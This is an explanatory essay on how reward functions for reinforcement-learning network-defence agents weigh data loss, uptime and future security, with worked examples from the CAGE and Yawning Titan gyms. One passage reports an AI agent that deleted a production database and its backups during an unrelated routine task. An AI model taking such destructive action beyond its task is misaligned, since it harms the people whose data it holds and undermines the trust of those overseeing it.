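# Reward functions for security agents: weighing data loss, uptime and long-term security

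## Why a security agent needs a reward function, and what it must weigh

In autonomous cyber defence, researchers try to build programs that can protect a network without a person approving every step. Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and learns over many attempts to favour actions that bring higher totals. The trained program is called the defending agent, or "blue agent" in the research literature. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and anything its designers leave out of it has no effect on what the agent learns.

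The main argument for such programs is speed. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that attackers now use language-model tools that can go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, observed there that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. A program could make that decision at once, but it needs a way to judge whether the outage is worth it.

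### One incident and four possible responses

Take a company's file server, on which forty people keep shared documents. An alert suggests that an intruder may have got in. The defending agent has four options:

- It can watch, by recording more of what happens on the server. Users notice nothing and later alerts carry more information, but a real intruder goes on copying files in the meantime.
- It can remove the malware by stopping the malicious program and deleting its files. The server stays up, or nearly so. The data are safe only if the agent has found everything the intruder left behind.
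- It can restore the server, which means rebuilding it from a clean image. This normally evicts the intruder. Nobody can open a file until the rebuild finishes, and documents saved since the last backup may disappear.
- It can isolate the server by cutting it off from the network. Files can no longer leave and the intruder can no longer reach other machines from there. The forty users lose the service as completely as they would in a crash.

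If the alert was a false alarm, restoring or isolating the server buys nothing and still costs an outage.

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trace a comparable intrusion through a small test network. The intruder enters a public web server through a known WordPress flaw, which produces a single alert that looks like one for any other malformed request. The intruder then guesses a weak password on a second machine, rewrites a scheduled script to gain full control of it, finds the database credentials and copies out the tables. Ordinary work makes the intrusion harder to spot. An administrator's health check looks exactly like a hostile scan, and a backup job overlaps with the intruder's session in the log. Isolating the web server early would have stopped the theft, but it would also have dropped the sessions of everyone using the server.

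### The incident as a learning problem

After a workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) set out the usual formulation in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. The formulation is based on the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the chosen action.

The state is the complete condition of the network, including whether an intruder is on the file server. An action is one of the agent's options, such as restoring the server. The observation is the part of the state the agent can see. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, it includes the number of new alerts on each machine and whether the machine is up, but not the most important fact, whether the machine is compromised. A problem with such a hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The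 policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. For example, after three alerts in a minute, the agent might isolate the machine with probability 0.7 and watch it with probability 0.3.

After each step the agent receives a reward, written $r$. Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step $t$ onwards:

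$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step it is in the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same penalty now. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, often a fixed number of steps. Du and Kiekintveld's episodes last 100 steps of five seconds each, or about eight minutes.

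Hicks and colleagues give an example of the kind of reward scheme that experts write, with −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose the scheme is applied to the file server over five steps, $\gamma$ is 0.9, a restore works immediately, and an intruder stays until evicted. Restoring the server at once and then leaving it alone returns about −0.7, whether or not there was an intruder. Leaving it alone from the start returns about −7.8 if the intruder is real and +0.4 if the alarm was false. Restoring therefore has the higher expected return when the probability of an intruder is above about 13%.

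Raising the penalty for restoring from 1 to 2 moves the break-even point to about 26%, although nothing about the server, the intruder or the forty users has changed. Whoever picks these numbers is deciding, possibly without realizing it, how strong the evidence must be before the agent interrupts people's work.

### Why training happens in a cyber gym

Reinforcement learning agents learn by making mistakes, and few companies would let them do so on a working network. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) also point out in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that current algorithms need thousands or even millions of rounds, each starting from a known state, and that resetting a real network that often would take far too long.

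Researchers therefore train defending agents in cyber gyms, which are simulated networks that accept an action and return an observation and a reward. Australia's defence science agency built CybORG, the most widely used gym, which hosts a series of competitions called the CAGE Challenges. In a 2023 joint report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute measured CybORG at an average of 3.15 milliseconds per step, or a million steps in under an hour. Du and Kiekintveld's network of real software takes five seconds per step, so a million steps would take 58 days.

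The attacking agent in a gym ("red agent" in the literature) plays the intruder, and in most gyms it follows a fixed script. Many gyms add user agents ("green agents"), which imitate ordinary staff opening files and visiting websites. Hicks and colleagues warn that without simulated users, a defending agent may learn to defend successfully while badly disrupting normal traffic. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, a 2025 paper on defence-funded research, describes a gym whose rewards depend on both what the attacking agent has compromised and whether user agents can reach critical services.

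Agents that succeed in a simulator can fail on real software. When CybORG's developers moved agents from the simulator to a matching network of real software, the success rate was only 66%, according to Du and Kiekintveld. Most of the evidence about reward functions comes from gyms, so it is stronger evidence of how a reward shapes learning than of what an agent would do on a company's file server.

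### Three kinds of data loss

"Data loss" covers theft, alteration and destruction, which are quite different harms. In theft, the intruder takes a copy and the owner keeps the original. The Equifax breach, on which Du and Kiekintveld based their scenario, exposed records on 147 million people this way. In alteration, the data stay where they are but are wrong, as when an intruder changes the account number on an invoice. In destruction, the data are gone or out of reach. The CSET and Turing Institute report opens with the example of HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion and that deleted software computers need to start up.

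Restoring a server can recover destroyed data, but only what was saved in the last good backup. It does nothing about files that an intruder has already copied. It corrects altered records only if someone notices the alteration and the backup predates it. Isolating the server stops further theft over the network, but a wiper already running on it can keep deleting files.

The same action can therefore reduce one loss and cause another. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent restores the file server at four in the afternoon, it evicts the intruder but may also delete a day's work by forty people, which to them is much like a small wiper attack. A restore can also erase the traces that investigators need to find out what the intruder took. Software agents with broad permissions have already done worse. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*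 describes how an AI agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task unrelated to security and deleted a whole production database along with its backups. A reward function that penalises only what the attacking agent does to data would give a defending agent no reason to avoid deleting data itself.

### The problem as the 2023 report stated it

CSET and the Turing Institute wrote that designers must create rewards that let agents "balance future security with current security", and must ensure that the system sets priorities among goals that can conflict, such as limiting data loss and maximising uptime.

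All four options for the file server involve a trade-off between data loss and uptime. An agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system can achieve it by switching them all off, so the reward must also account for uptime. The agent must also weigh immediate harm against future risk. A restored server may still have the weakness that let the intruder in, and fixing it could require another hour of downtime today to prevent a break-in that may or may not come next month. Watching the intruder for ten more minutes might reveal how they got in, but more files would be stolen in the meantime.

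Human defenders face the same conflict, and official advice does not resolve it. In December 2026 a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to make sure they can isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services going, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. Staff can work out what that means case by case, but a conventional reward function must specify beforehand how many hours of outage are as bad as a given number of stolen files. One answer is unlikely to suit everyone. Oesch and colleagues note that companies rank confidentiality, integrity and availability differently, and that a company's ranking can change over time.

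### Why network defence is harder to score than chess

Reinforcement learning became known for programs that beat expert players at Atari games, then at Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. The method applies to chess almost without adjustment because both players see the whole board, the rules are short, and the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which supplies the reward.

Unlike chess, network defence has no natural end. An evicted intruder can come back days later, and a training episode stops after a set number of steps mainly because it has to stop somewhere. Hicks and colleagues caution that this cut-off biases agents towards short-term wins, when some intruders sit in a network for months or years before they act. The agent also cannot see most of the network. It has only alerts to go by, and a clever intruder may have arranged for some of them to mislead. Above all, network defence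 has no natural score comparable to checkmate, so somebody has to decide how bad it is when forty people cannot open their files for an hour.

Researchers often cite the number of possible actions as another obstacle, but the evidence on this seems less discouraging. CSET and the Turing Institute calculate that ten computers, each with ten programs that have ten security settings, give a thousand possible actions, compared with at most 361 legal moves in Go. But the Dota 2 agent could consider about 80,000 actions, while the second CAGE Challenge offered only 158, of which the winner used 36. Oesch and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as a natural choice for defence because it has coped with games as large as StarCraft, though they also insist that cybersecurity "cannot be reduced to a single game". More computing power may help an agent handle a large game, but it does not determine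 how the game should be scored.

### What was in use by late 2026

The 2023 report found that nobody had used an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, and a year later Oesch and colleagues still described such agents as unused in practice. Since then, researchers have moved some agents out of pure simulation. Hicks and colleagues report that a British defence programme transferred an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware with "some success", and that this took a good deal of engineering effort.

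*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) may report the most informative trial so far. The trial ran an automated attack tool for two hours against a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated users. The defending agents could power off a machine or isolate it, and the score combined losses from the attack with losses from interrupted service. A hand-written rule-based agent blocked the attacker well but interrupted service heavily because it acted on every alert. One agent trained by reinforcement learning consistently beat it on the combined score. Five people with experience in log analysis did better than every agent and handled false alarms better. Five is a small group, but as with the file server, the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing when to leave a machine alone.

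In November 2026, Du and Kiekintveld went further and trained an agent directly on a network of eight machines running real software. Training took three days on one graphics processor. The agent's losses were about half those of two standard learning algorithms. The attackers followed two fixed scripts and software simulated the users, so this setup was also less realistic than a production network.

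Defenders built on language models have come closer to everyday use, mostly for finding and fixing software flaws. Google says its AI Threat Defense product combines Gemini and other models to do this, including by automated patching, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*. Two British government pilots helped to find and patch over 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Repairing flaws before an attack involves fewer hard choices than deciding, during one, whether to cut off a server that people are using.

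Official bodies remain cautious about using AI agents for live response. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders who copy attackers' use of AI agents risk breaking things, and the agency proposed automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means advising a person. Britain's national programme for agentic defence, Cyber Shield, was still being planned at the time. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded to the new attack tools on 30 November 2026 by urging organisations, among other things, to designate the personnel authorised to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Published trials of reinforcement-learning defenders have not gone beyond test networks, though a vendor may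 be running one on live customer networks without having published anything about it.

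## What the reward counts: attacker access, lost data and interrupted service

Most reward functions for defending agents are sums. At each step, the simulator checks a list of conditions, or terms, such as whether the attacker controls a certain machine or whether a user failed to reach a service. It then adds up the numbers that the designers assigned to the conditions that hold. Designers must separately decide how large those numbers should be, but they can do this only for harms that have a term.

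### Machines under the attacker's control

CAGE Challenge 2, a 2022 competition built on the CybORG gym, simulates a company network of 13 machines. Five of them are ordinary staff computers. The attacking agent has to move from one of these to an enterprise machine and from there to the operational server, where it can shut down a critical service. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, give the defending agent's penalties:

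| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls a staff computer | −0.1 per step |
| Attacker controls a lesser machine in the operational subnet | −0.1 per step |
| Attacker controls an enterprise machine | −1 per step |
| Attacker controls the operational server | −1 per step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 each time |
| Defender restores a machine | −1 each time |

If an attacker holds one staff computer and one enterprise machine, the defending agent therefore loses 1.1 points per step until it evicts the attacker. Four of the six terms measure access, which a simulator can record exactly. Access is also a reasonable stand-in for harm, since an intruder in full control of a machine can read, change or delete anything on it.

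Bates and colleagues object that these classes are too coarse. All staff computers carry the same penalty, although some are easier to break into than others. A lesser operational machine carries the same small penalty as a staff computer, although an attacker there is closer to the operational server. The penalty when an attacker controls the operational server is no larger than for an enterprise machine, even though the attacker is then one action away from triggering the 10-point penalty.

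The objection is weaker than it may look, because an agent maximises the return, not the reward for a single step. With enough training, it should learn that losing the operational server tends to lead to a loss of 10 soon afterwards, whatever the table assigns to the step in between. But it can only learn this about routes that its training attackers take. If they never go through the lesser operational machines, the agent could learn to treat those machines as unimportant and be unprepared for an attacker in testing who uses them.

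The reward also depends on when the count is taken. Gyms usually compute it at the end of a step, after both sides have acted. In an example from Bates and colleagues, the attacker holds three machines partway through a step, and the defender clears one before the step ends. An end-of-step count is therefore two, which leaves out whatever the attacker did on the cleared machine.

### Fixed charges on the defender's actions

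CAGE 2 deducts one point when the defender restores a machine, to account for the outage this causes. The summary of actions in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) shows restoring as the only defensive action with a negative reward. The milder "remove" action has no listed penalty, but it works only against an attacker without privileged access. The penalty for restoring is the same for an idle computer as for a busy server.

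It also does little to discourage restoring. Bates and colleagues trained agents on the standard CAGE 2 reward, in a faster reimplementation of the gym, and counted their actions over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. On average, the agents restored a machine about 86 times per episode, and 57 of those restores were of the few enterprise machines. At one point each, restores account for most of the roughly 99 points the agents lose per episode. On a real network, rebuilding a few servers 57 times in quick succession would keep them offline almost constantly, but the score does not depend on whether anyone needed them.

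Yawning Titan, a more abstract gym that represents a network as a graph of connected nodes, puts a price on more of the defender's options. Bates and colleagues took these values from its public code, leaving out some further conditions:

| Defender's action or state of the network | Reward |
|---|---|
| Isolate a node | −10 |
| Add a deceptive node (a fake machine that lures attackers) | −8 |
| Restore a node | −1 |
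| Make a node safe | −0.5 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5, plus 4 times the reduction |
| Scan the network | 0 |
| Reconnect a node | 0 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| More than 30% of nodes compromised | −1 per compromised node |

The bonus for doing nothing encourages restraint, which makes sense when most alerts are false. Combined with the 30% threshold, however, it can also reward an agent for ignoring an attack. In a network of 50 nodes, an attacker can hold 15 without triggering any penalty, and a sixteenth brings a penalty of 16 points per step. On the listed terms, an agent that does nothing while an attacker holds 15 nodes earns half a point per step. Those 15 could include the company's main file server, since the compromise penalty treats all nodes alike.

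The penalty for isolating a node has a different problem. The designer presumably meant the 10 points to represent lost service, but the agent loses them once, when it cuts the node off, whether the outage lasts one step or ninety. After that, none of the listed terms gives the agent a reason to reconnect the node, even though reconnecting carries no penalty.

Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and note that their sizes have no clear justification. They group Yawning Titan with CybORG and PrimAITE, another training gym, as having heavily engineered rewards. For their experiments, they use a simplified version of the reward that deducts 0.5 for restoring a node and 0.25 for placing a decoy on one, because they consider rebuilding a machine more disruptive than briefly disturbing one of its services. Their version also deducts 0.1 for doing nothing, whereas the original adds 0.5.

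### What users could not do

CAGE Challenge 4, released in February 2024, measures interruption through simulated users. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published the rules in *CAGE Challenge 4*. The network belongs to a military base that coordinates drone patrols. It has a headquarters, a contractor's network that controls the drones, and two deployed networks, A and B, each divided into a restricted and an operational zone. Five defending agents share the work because the challenge was meant to test learning by teams of agents, according to Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. None of the five protects the contractor's network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold.

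User agents do local work on their own machines or try to reach services elsewhere. The defending team starts at 0 and can only lose points, which it does when:

- a user's local work fails, for example because a defender is restoring that machine;
- a user cannot reach a service, for example because a defender has blocked the traffic;
- a user reaches a service that the attacker has compromised, or the attacker uses its "Impact" action to stop an operational service.

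Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* that the defenders lose the same number of points for a blocked user whether the attacker or a defender caused the failure. Unlike in CAGE 2, the published rules don't penalize the defenders just because the attacker controls a machine. They lose points only when a user is blocked or the attacker stops a service.

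The values depend on where the failure happens and on the phase of the mission. Each cell below gives the penalties for Phase 1, Phase 2A and Phase 2B, in that order:

| Zone | Local work fails | Service out of reach | Attacker impact, or user reaches a compromised service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | −1 / −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −1 | −3 / −3 / −3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 0 / 0 | −5 / 0 / 0 | −5 / 0 / 0 |
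| Restricted Zone A | −1 / −2 / −1 | −3 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −3 / −3 |
| Operational Zone A | −1 / −10 / −1 | −1 / 0 / −1 | −1 / −10 / −1 |
| Restricted Zone B | −1 / −1 / −2 | −3 / −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −3 |
| Operational Zone B | −1 / −1 / −10 | −1 / −1 / 0 | −1 / −1 / −10 |
| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

In Phase 1, all missions have the same low priority. In Phase 2A, the mission in network A is under way, and the penalty for a failure of local work in its operational zone is ten times as large as in Phase 1. The same change applies to network B in Phase 2B. TTCP says the penalties change to reflect how critical each machine is to current operations.

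Some penalties fall when a mission starts, and the reason seems to be the list of permitted connections, which also changes with the phase. During mission A, Operational Zone A disconnects from every other network and Restricted Zone A connects only to headquarters. Fewer users are then supposed to reach services there, and the penalties for failing to do so drop to 0 and 1. This does not explain every cell. The contractor network's penalties drop to 0 in Phase 2A although it keeps its links to headquarters and to Restricted Zone B. The two missions are not quite mirror images either: Restricted Zone A keeps penalties of 3 while mission B runs, but Restricted Zone B has penalties of only 1 while mission A runs. (When Hemberg and colleagues reprint the table, they have a 3 where the official page has a 1 for unreachable services in Restricted Zone B during Phase 2B.)

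The changing values give the defenders a reason to clean up early. If a machine in Operational Zone A looks suspicious towards the end of Phase 1, the defenders lose 1 point for each time the interrupted user tries and fails to work, compared with 10 points once the mission has begun. A company might likewise prefer to rebuild its payroll server in the middle of the month, and a fixed penalty for restoring would not reflect that preference.

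Penalties add up across many users. In a sample run that TTCP (2024) published with the software, placeholder agents acting as defenders averaged −18,386 points, or about −37 per step over the standard 500-step episode.

### The same outage scored two ways

CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan apply a fixed penalty to the disruptive action, while CAGE 4 bases its penalty on what users could not do. Suppose a defending agent in CAGE 4 begins to restore a machine, and the attacker does nothing during that step that would incur a penalty. The fixed penalty below is CAGE 2's, and the measured penalty comes from CAGE 4's published table. That table has no entry for the restore itself, although CAGE 4's software does penalize it.

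| Machine under restoration | What users attempt in this step | Fixed charge | Measured penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff computer, Operational Zone A, Phase 1 | Its user tries to work | −1 | −1 |
| Same computer, Phase 2A | Its user tries to work | −1 | −10 |
| Same computer, Phase 2A | Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Server, Restricted Zone A, Phase 1 | Three users try to reach it | −1 | −9 |
| Same server, Phase 2A | Three users try to reach it | −1 | −3 |
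| Server, Operational Zone A, Phase 2A | Three users try to reach it | −1 | 0 |

In Phase 1, three users of the server in Restricted Zone A each fail, and each failure carries a 3-point penalty, for a total of 9. A restore in CAGE 4 takes five steps, so the gap between the measured penalty and the fixed penalty widens as the restore goes on. The fixed penalty stays at 1, but the measured penalty reaches 50 if the user of the staff computer tries to work at every step during Phase 2A.

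The last row looks like an oversight. Operational Zone A is still allowed to connect to itself during mission A, so users inside it can keep requesting services from one another. Under the published table, a server that fails to provide those services at the most critical time and place carries no penalty unless local work also fails.

Measured penalties are also more sensible when a defender isolates machines. When mission A begins, the rules call for Operational Zone A to disconnect from the other networks. A defender that closes those links loses no points, because no user should be trying to cross them. Under a fixed penalty like Yawning Titan's, the same defender would lose 10 points for each machine it cut off, even though it was following the rules.

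They can also lower the score when agents respond to false alarms. About 1% of user actions in CAGE 4 trigger a false alert. If fifty users act at each of 500 steps, an episode produces about 250 false alerts. A team of agents that restored a machine after each alert would take machines offline for a total of 1,250 machine-steps and lose points whenever somebody tried to use an offline machine.

A fixed penalty still has advantages. It needs no simulated users, and the agent receives it immediately after the action that caused it. A measured penalty is noisier, because the penalty for restoring a computer can be 0 or 50 points depending on whether the computer's user was busy. It is also only as realistic as the simulated users. Those in CAGE 4 choose at random between local work and reaching a service, so they have no deadlines and do not work around a server that is down. On a working network,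 the defender would have to infer users' failed attempts from logs, which would not show users who gave up without trying.

Measured penalties still seem clearly better for judging uptime, because they at least depend on whether anyone wanted the service. A fixed penalty can approximate this only if its designer already knows how many people use each machine, when they use it, and how long each outage will last.

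### Stolen, altered and deleted data

None of the published terms in these three functions measures how much data left the network or how sensitive it was, partly because the simulated networks contain no data worth stealing. The attacking agent in CAGE 2 can find machines, break into them, gain higher privileges and disrupt the operational server. In CAGE 4 it can also degrade a machine, for instance by dropping keystrokes, and withdraw from it. The attacker cannot copy a customer database or change an account number in either simulation. Yawning Titan is even more abstract, describing each node by its connections, its vulnerability and whether the attacker has compromised it.

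CAGE 2 comes closest to covering theft, since it penalises access to machines where data would be. But the penalty grows with the length of the intruder's stay, so the defender can lose more points for an intrusion in which nothing is stolen than for a theft. Suppose an intruder copies the entire customer database from an enterprise machine within a single step and leaves. The defender loses 1 point, and the penalty stops once the intruder is gone, even though the data has been stolen. If a second intruder stays on the same machine for thirty steps and copies nothing, the defender loses 30 points.

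CAGE 4 would do worse on theft. Under the published table, the defenders would lose no points if an intruder copied files without using Impact or interfering with a user's work, provided no user connected to a compromised service. They could also lose no points for an altered invoice, because a user agent's work either succeeds or fails, and opening a document with a wrong account number would count as success.

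CAGE 4's reward counts destroyed data only through its effect on work. If an attacker wiped a machine so that its user could no longer work, the defenders would lose points until they restored it. The penalty would end once the machine was running again, even if the files were never recovered. Likewise, when a defender deletes documents by restoring a machine from an old backup, the reward counts the five steps of outage but not the lost documents.

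By contrast, C-CyberBattleSim, a gym whose agent appears to play the attacker, rewards collecting data as well as taking over machines. These defending agents lose no points when an attacker collects data. To add that penalty, designers would have to put files into the simulated network, rate their sensitivity and record which ones the attacker has copied. This would take a good deal of work but is not obviously difficult, since the simulator has complete information about every machine. It would be harder on a real network, where the owner may not discover what an intruder took until long afterwards, if at all.

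These functions also leave out any harm that comes after the episode. The defender loses 0.1 points when an intruder takes over a staff computer in the last step of a CAGE 2 episode, even if the passwords on it would have let the intruder into the rest of the network the next day. Hemberg and colleagues ran the CAGE 4 scenario for only 75 steps, to save computing time, and found that some of their randomly generated starting defenders had a perfect score of 0. The attackers were present, since in this scenario they always hold at least one machine in the contractor's network, but they had probably not yet done anything that loses the defender points.

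## How much each loss weighs against the others

Once designers have decided what to count, they must decide how much each item matters. The usual method, as O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, is a weighted sum of penalties:

$$r_t = -\left(w_1 c_{1,t} + w_2 c_{2,t} + \dots + w_n c_{n,t}\right)$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the amount of harm $i$ in step $t$, such as the number of machines an intruder controls or the number of users who cannot open a file, and $w_i$ is the weight of that harm.

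The ratio of any two weights is an exchange rate between the losses, even if the designer never considered it. Suppose an hour of outage has a weight of 2 and a stolen file has a weight of 0.5. An agent that maximises this reward will accept an hour of outage to save five files, but not to save three. Leaving a harm out of the sum gives it a weight of zero, so the agent will accept any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere.

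Only the ratios between the weights determine which policy is best. If a designer multiplies every weight by ten, every return grows tenfold and the ranking of policies stays the same. Absolute size can still matter in training, because learning algorithms based on neural networks are sensitive to it as well as to relative size, as Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) found in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. A designer who adjusts one penalty until training goes well may therefore change its ratio to the others without having changed their mind about which harm is worse.

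### The exchange rates in CAGE 2

The penalties in CAGE 2 imply these rates:

| This event | Costs the defending agent as much as |
|---|---|
| Restoring any machine | One step with an intruder in control of an enterprise machine |
| Restoring any machine | Ten steps with an intruder in control of a staff computer |
| One disruption of the operational server | Restoring ten machines |
| One disruption of the operational server | 100 steps with an intruder in control of a staff computer |

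The penalty for restoring a machine represents the outage, and Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks explain that the other penalties reflect how important each machine is to the company. These are reasons to penalize restores and to set higher penalties for servers than for staff computers, but a designer can't use them to decide whether a restore should carry the same penalty as one step of intrusion or thirty.

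The first two rates determine how much evidence the agent needs before it restores a machine. Restoring costs 1 point. If the machine is compromised with probability $p$ and the intruder would otherwise stay for $n$ steps, leaving it alone costs $p \times n$ points on an enterprise machine and a tenth of that on a staff computer. Ignoring discounting and anything the intruder does elsewhere, restoring pays above these probabilities:

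| Steps the intruder would stay | Enterprise machine | Staff computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Never |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 50 | 2% | 20% |

At a threshold of 5%, nineteen of every twenty restores rebuild a clean server. The reward therefore encourages the agent to rebuild enterprise machines on weak evidence and to tolerate intruders on staff computers. The agent has even less reason to restore the staff computer where the attack begins, because the defender in CAGE 2 can never completely remove the intruder from it. Restoring that computer directly gains more reward than it loses only if the intruder needs more than ten steps to regain full control.

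Bates and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this works against the defender. An attacker has to pass through the staff computers to reach the operational server, so leaving it on those computers keeps it closer to the server. Training can teach the agent about those later losses, but the direct penalties favor leaving the attacker there, and the agents they trained on this reward concentrated their restores on enterprise machines.

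The penalty for intruder access is also the same on the operational server as on an enterprise machine, so the agent loses no extra points directly when an intruder gets closer to the target. But if an intruder on the operational server has an even chance of disrupting it in the next step, leaving the intruder there carries an expected penalty of 6 points, 1 for the access and 5 for the risk of disruption. The agent can learn only from experience that an intruder there is more dangerous than one on an enterprise machine.

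The large penalty for a disruption may have side effects. Bates and colleagues suspect that agents trained on this reward may be sacrificing enterprise machines to keep the attacker away from the operational server, though they also consider other explanations. They call this strategy untenable for a real network.

The relative weights of losses also depend on seemingly unrelated details of the simulation. O'Driscoll and colleagues enlarged the CAGE 2 network from three enterprise servers to six and kept the penalties the same. In the original network, an intruder in control of all the enterprise servers costs 3 points per step, so it takes four steps to do more damage than one disruption of the operational server. In the larger network, the intruder costs 6 points per step, so it takes only two. Enlarging the network therefore halved the weight of disrupting the operational server relative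 to losing all the enterprise servers, although nobody had decided that the operational server mattered less.

The length of a step has a similar effect, because the agent loses reward once for a restore but at every step while an intruder is present. If steps last an hour, one restore counts as much as an hour of intrusion on an enterprise server. With the five-second steps that Du and Kiekintveld used, the same weights would make a restore count as much as five seconds of intrusion. A designer who shortens a simulator's steps has to rescale the weights to keep the same preferences.

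### When isolating a server pays

Weights are easier to judge in money. In the following example, all the figures are invented. A company's order system may have an intruder. Isolating it would take two hours and cost 9,000 an hour in lost business, or 18,000 in total. A breach would cost 600,000. If isolation is certain to prevent the breach, and $p$ is the probability that a breach would otherwise happen, isolating pays when

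$$p \times 600{,}000 > 18{,}000, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 3\%$$

In general, the threshold is the cost of the outage divided by the cost of the breach. It moves as follows:

| Cost of the outage | Breach costs 150,000 | Breach costs 600,000 | Breach costs 3,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 3% | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| 18,000 | 12% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 60% | 15% | 3% |

The figure of 3% appears three times because only the ratio of the two costs matters. A small shop and a large bank could use the same threshold if both costs are larger at the bank by the same factor. A single company may need several thresholds, because an outage that costs 4,500 on a Sunday night could cost 90,000 on the busiest morning of the year. That morning, the company should demand twenty times as much evidence before it isolates the system.

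With a threshold of 3%, staff would see an agent that is almost always wrong, although the policy breaks even on average. If the company isolated the system 100 times when the probability of a breach was exactly 3%, about 97 of the outages would be unnecessary. The 100 outages would cost 1.8 million in total, the same as the three breaches they would prevent.

The calculation also assumes that isolation works perfectly. If the intruder has already copied a third of the data, and the damage is proportional to the amount copied, isolation can save only 400,000 and the threshold rises to 4.5%. If instead isolation has only a 50% chance of stopping the intruder, because there may be a second way in, the threshold is 6%. An agent therefore needs an estimate of how well isolation works as well as of the two costs, although in a simulator it can learn how well isolation works from experience.

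### Costs from research on intrusion detection

Twenty years before CAGE 2, Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, worked on the same problem for intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network and raise alerts. Their system did not learn by reinforcement. It classified each connection as normal or as a type of attack, and then compared the damage from that attack with the cost of responding. They gave each type of attack these relative costs:

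| Attack | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a machine, gained by someone logged in to it | 100 | 40 |
| Full control of a machine, gained from another machine | 100 | 60 |
| Ordinary user access from outside, in a single event | 50 | 20 |
| Ordinary user access from outside, over several events | 50 | 40 |
| Denial of service by crashing a system | 30 | 10 |
| Denial of service by flooding it | 30 | 15 |
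| Fast scan of the network | 2 | 5 |
| Slow, stealthy scan of the network | 2 | 7 |

Lee and colleagues multiplied the damage by the importance of the target, which was 5 for a firewall or router, 4 for a mail or web server, 2 for a Unix workstation and 1 for a Windows one. A denial-of-service attack therefore causes 150 points of damage on a firewall and 60 on a Unix workstation. The system responds if the damage is at least as large as the cost of responding, and otherwise only logs the event. For this comparison, they assumed the attack would succeed completely.

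The importance of the target affects the size of the costs but not the decision to respond. Lee and colleagues multiply both the damage cost and the response cost by the target's importance points, so the points cancel out when the two are compared. They reasonably assume that responding on an important machine is more disruptive. As a result, the system ignores a scan whether it targets the main firewall or an old desktop computer.

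Their treatment of false alarms is more useful for reward design. When the system mistakenly blocks a legitimate user, they suggest giving it the same penalty as for a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, since the user experiences both in much the same way. Designers can then penalize lost uptime consistently, whoever caused the outage, as CAGE 4 does.

With these figures, one can work out how sure the system should be before it acts. Take an alert that someone logged in to a machine is gaining full control of it. If the alert is right with probability $p$, responding costs 40 for the response plus 30 if the user was innocent, and ignoring it costs 100 if the attack was real. Responding pays when

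$$40 + 30(1-p) < 100p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 54\%$$

This is eighteen times the threshold in the order-system example, because Lee and colleagues set the cost of responding at 40% of the damage, compared with 3% in the example. Their own rule doesn't use $p$. It works well only if the classifier is rarely wrong. Theirs had an error rate below 0.2% on its test data.

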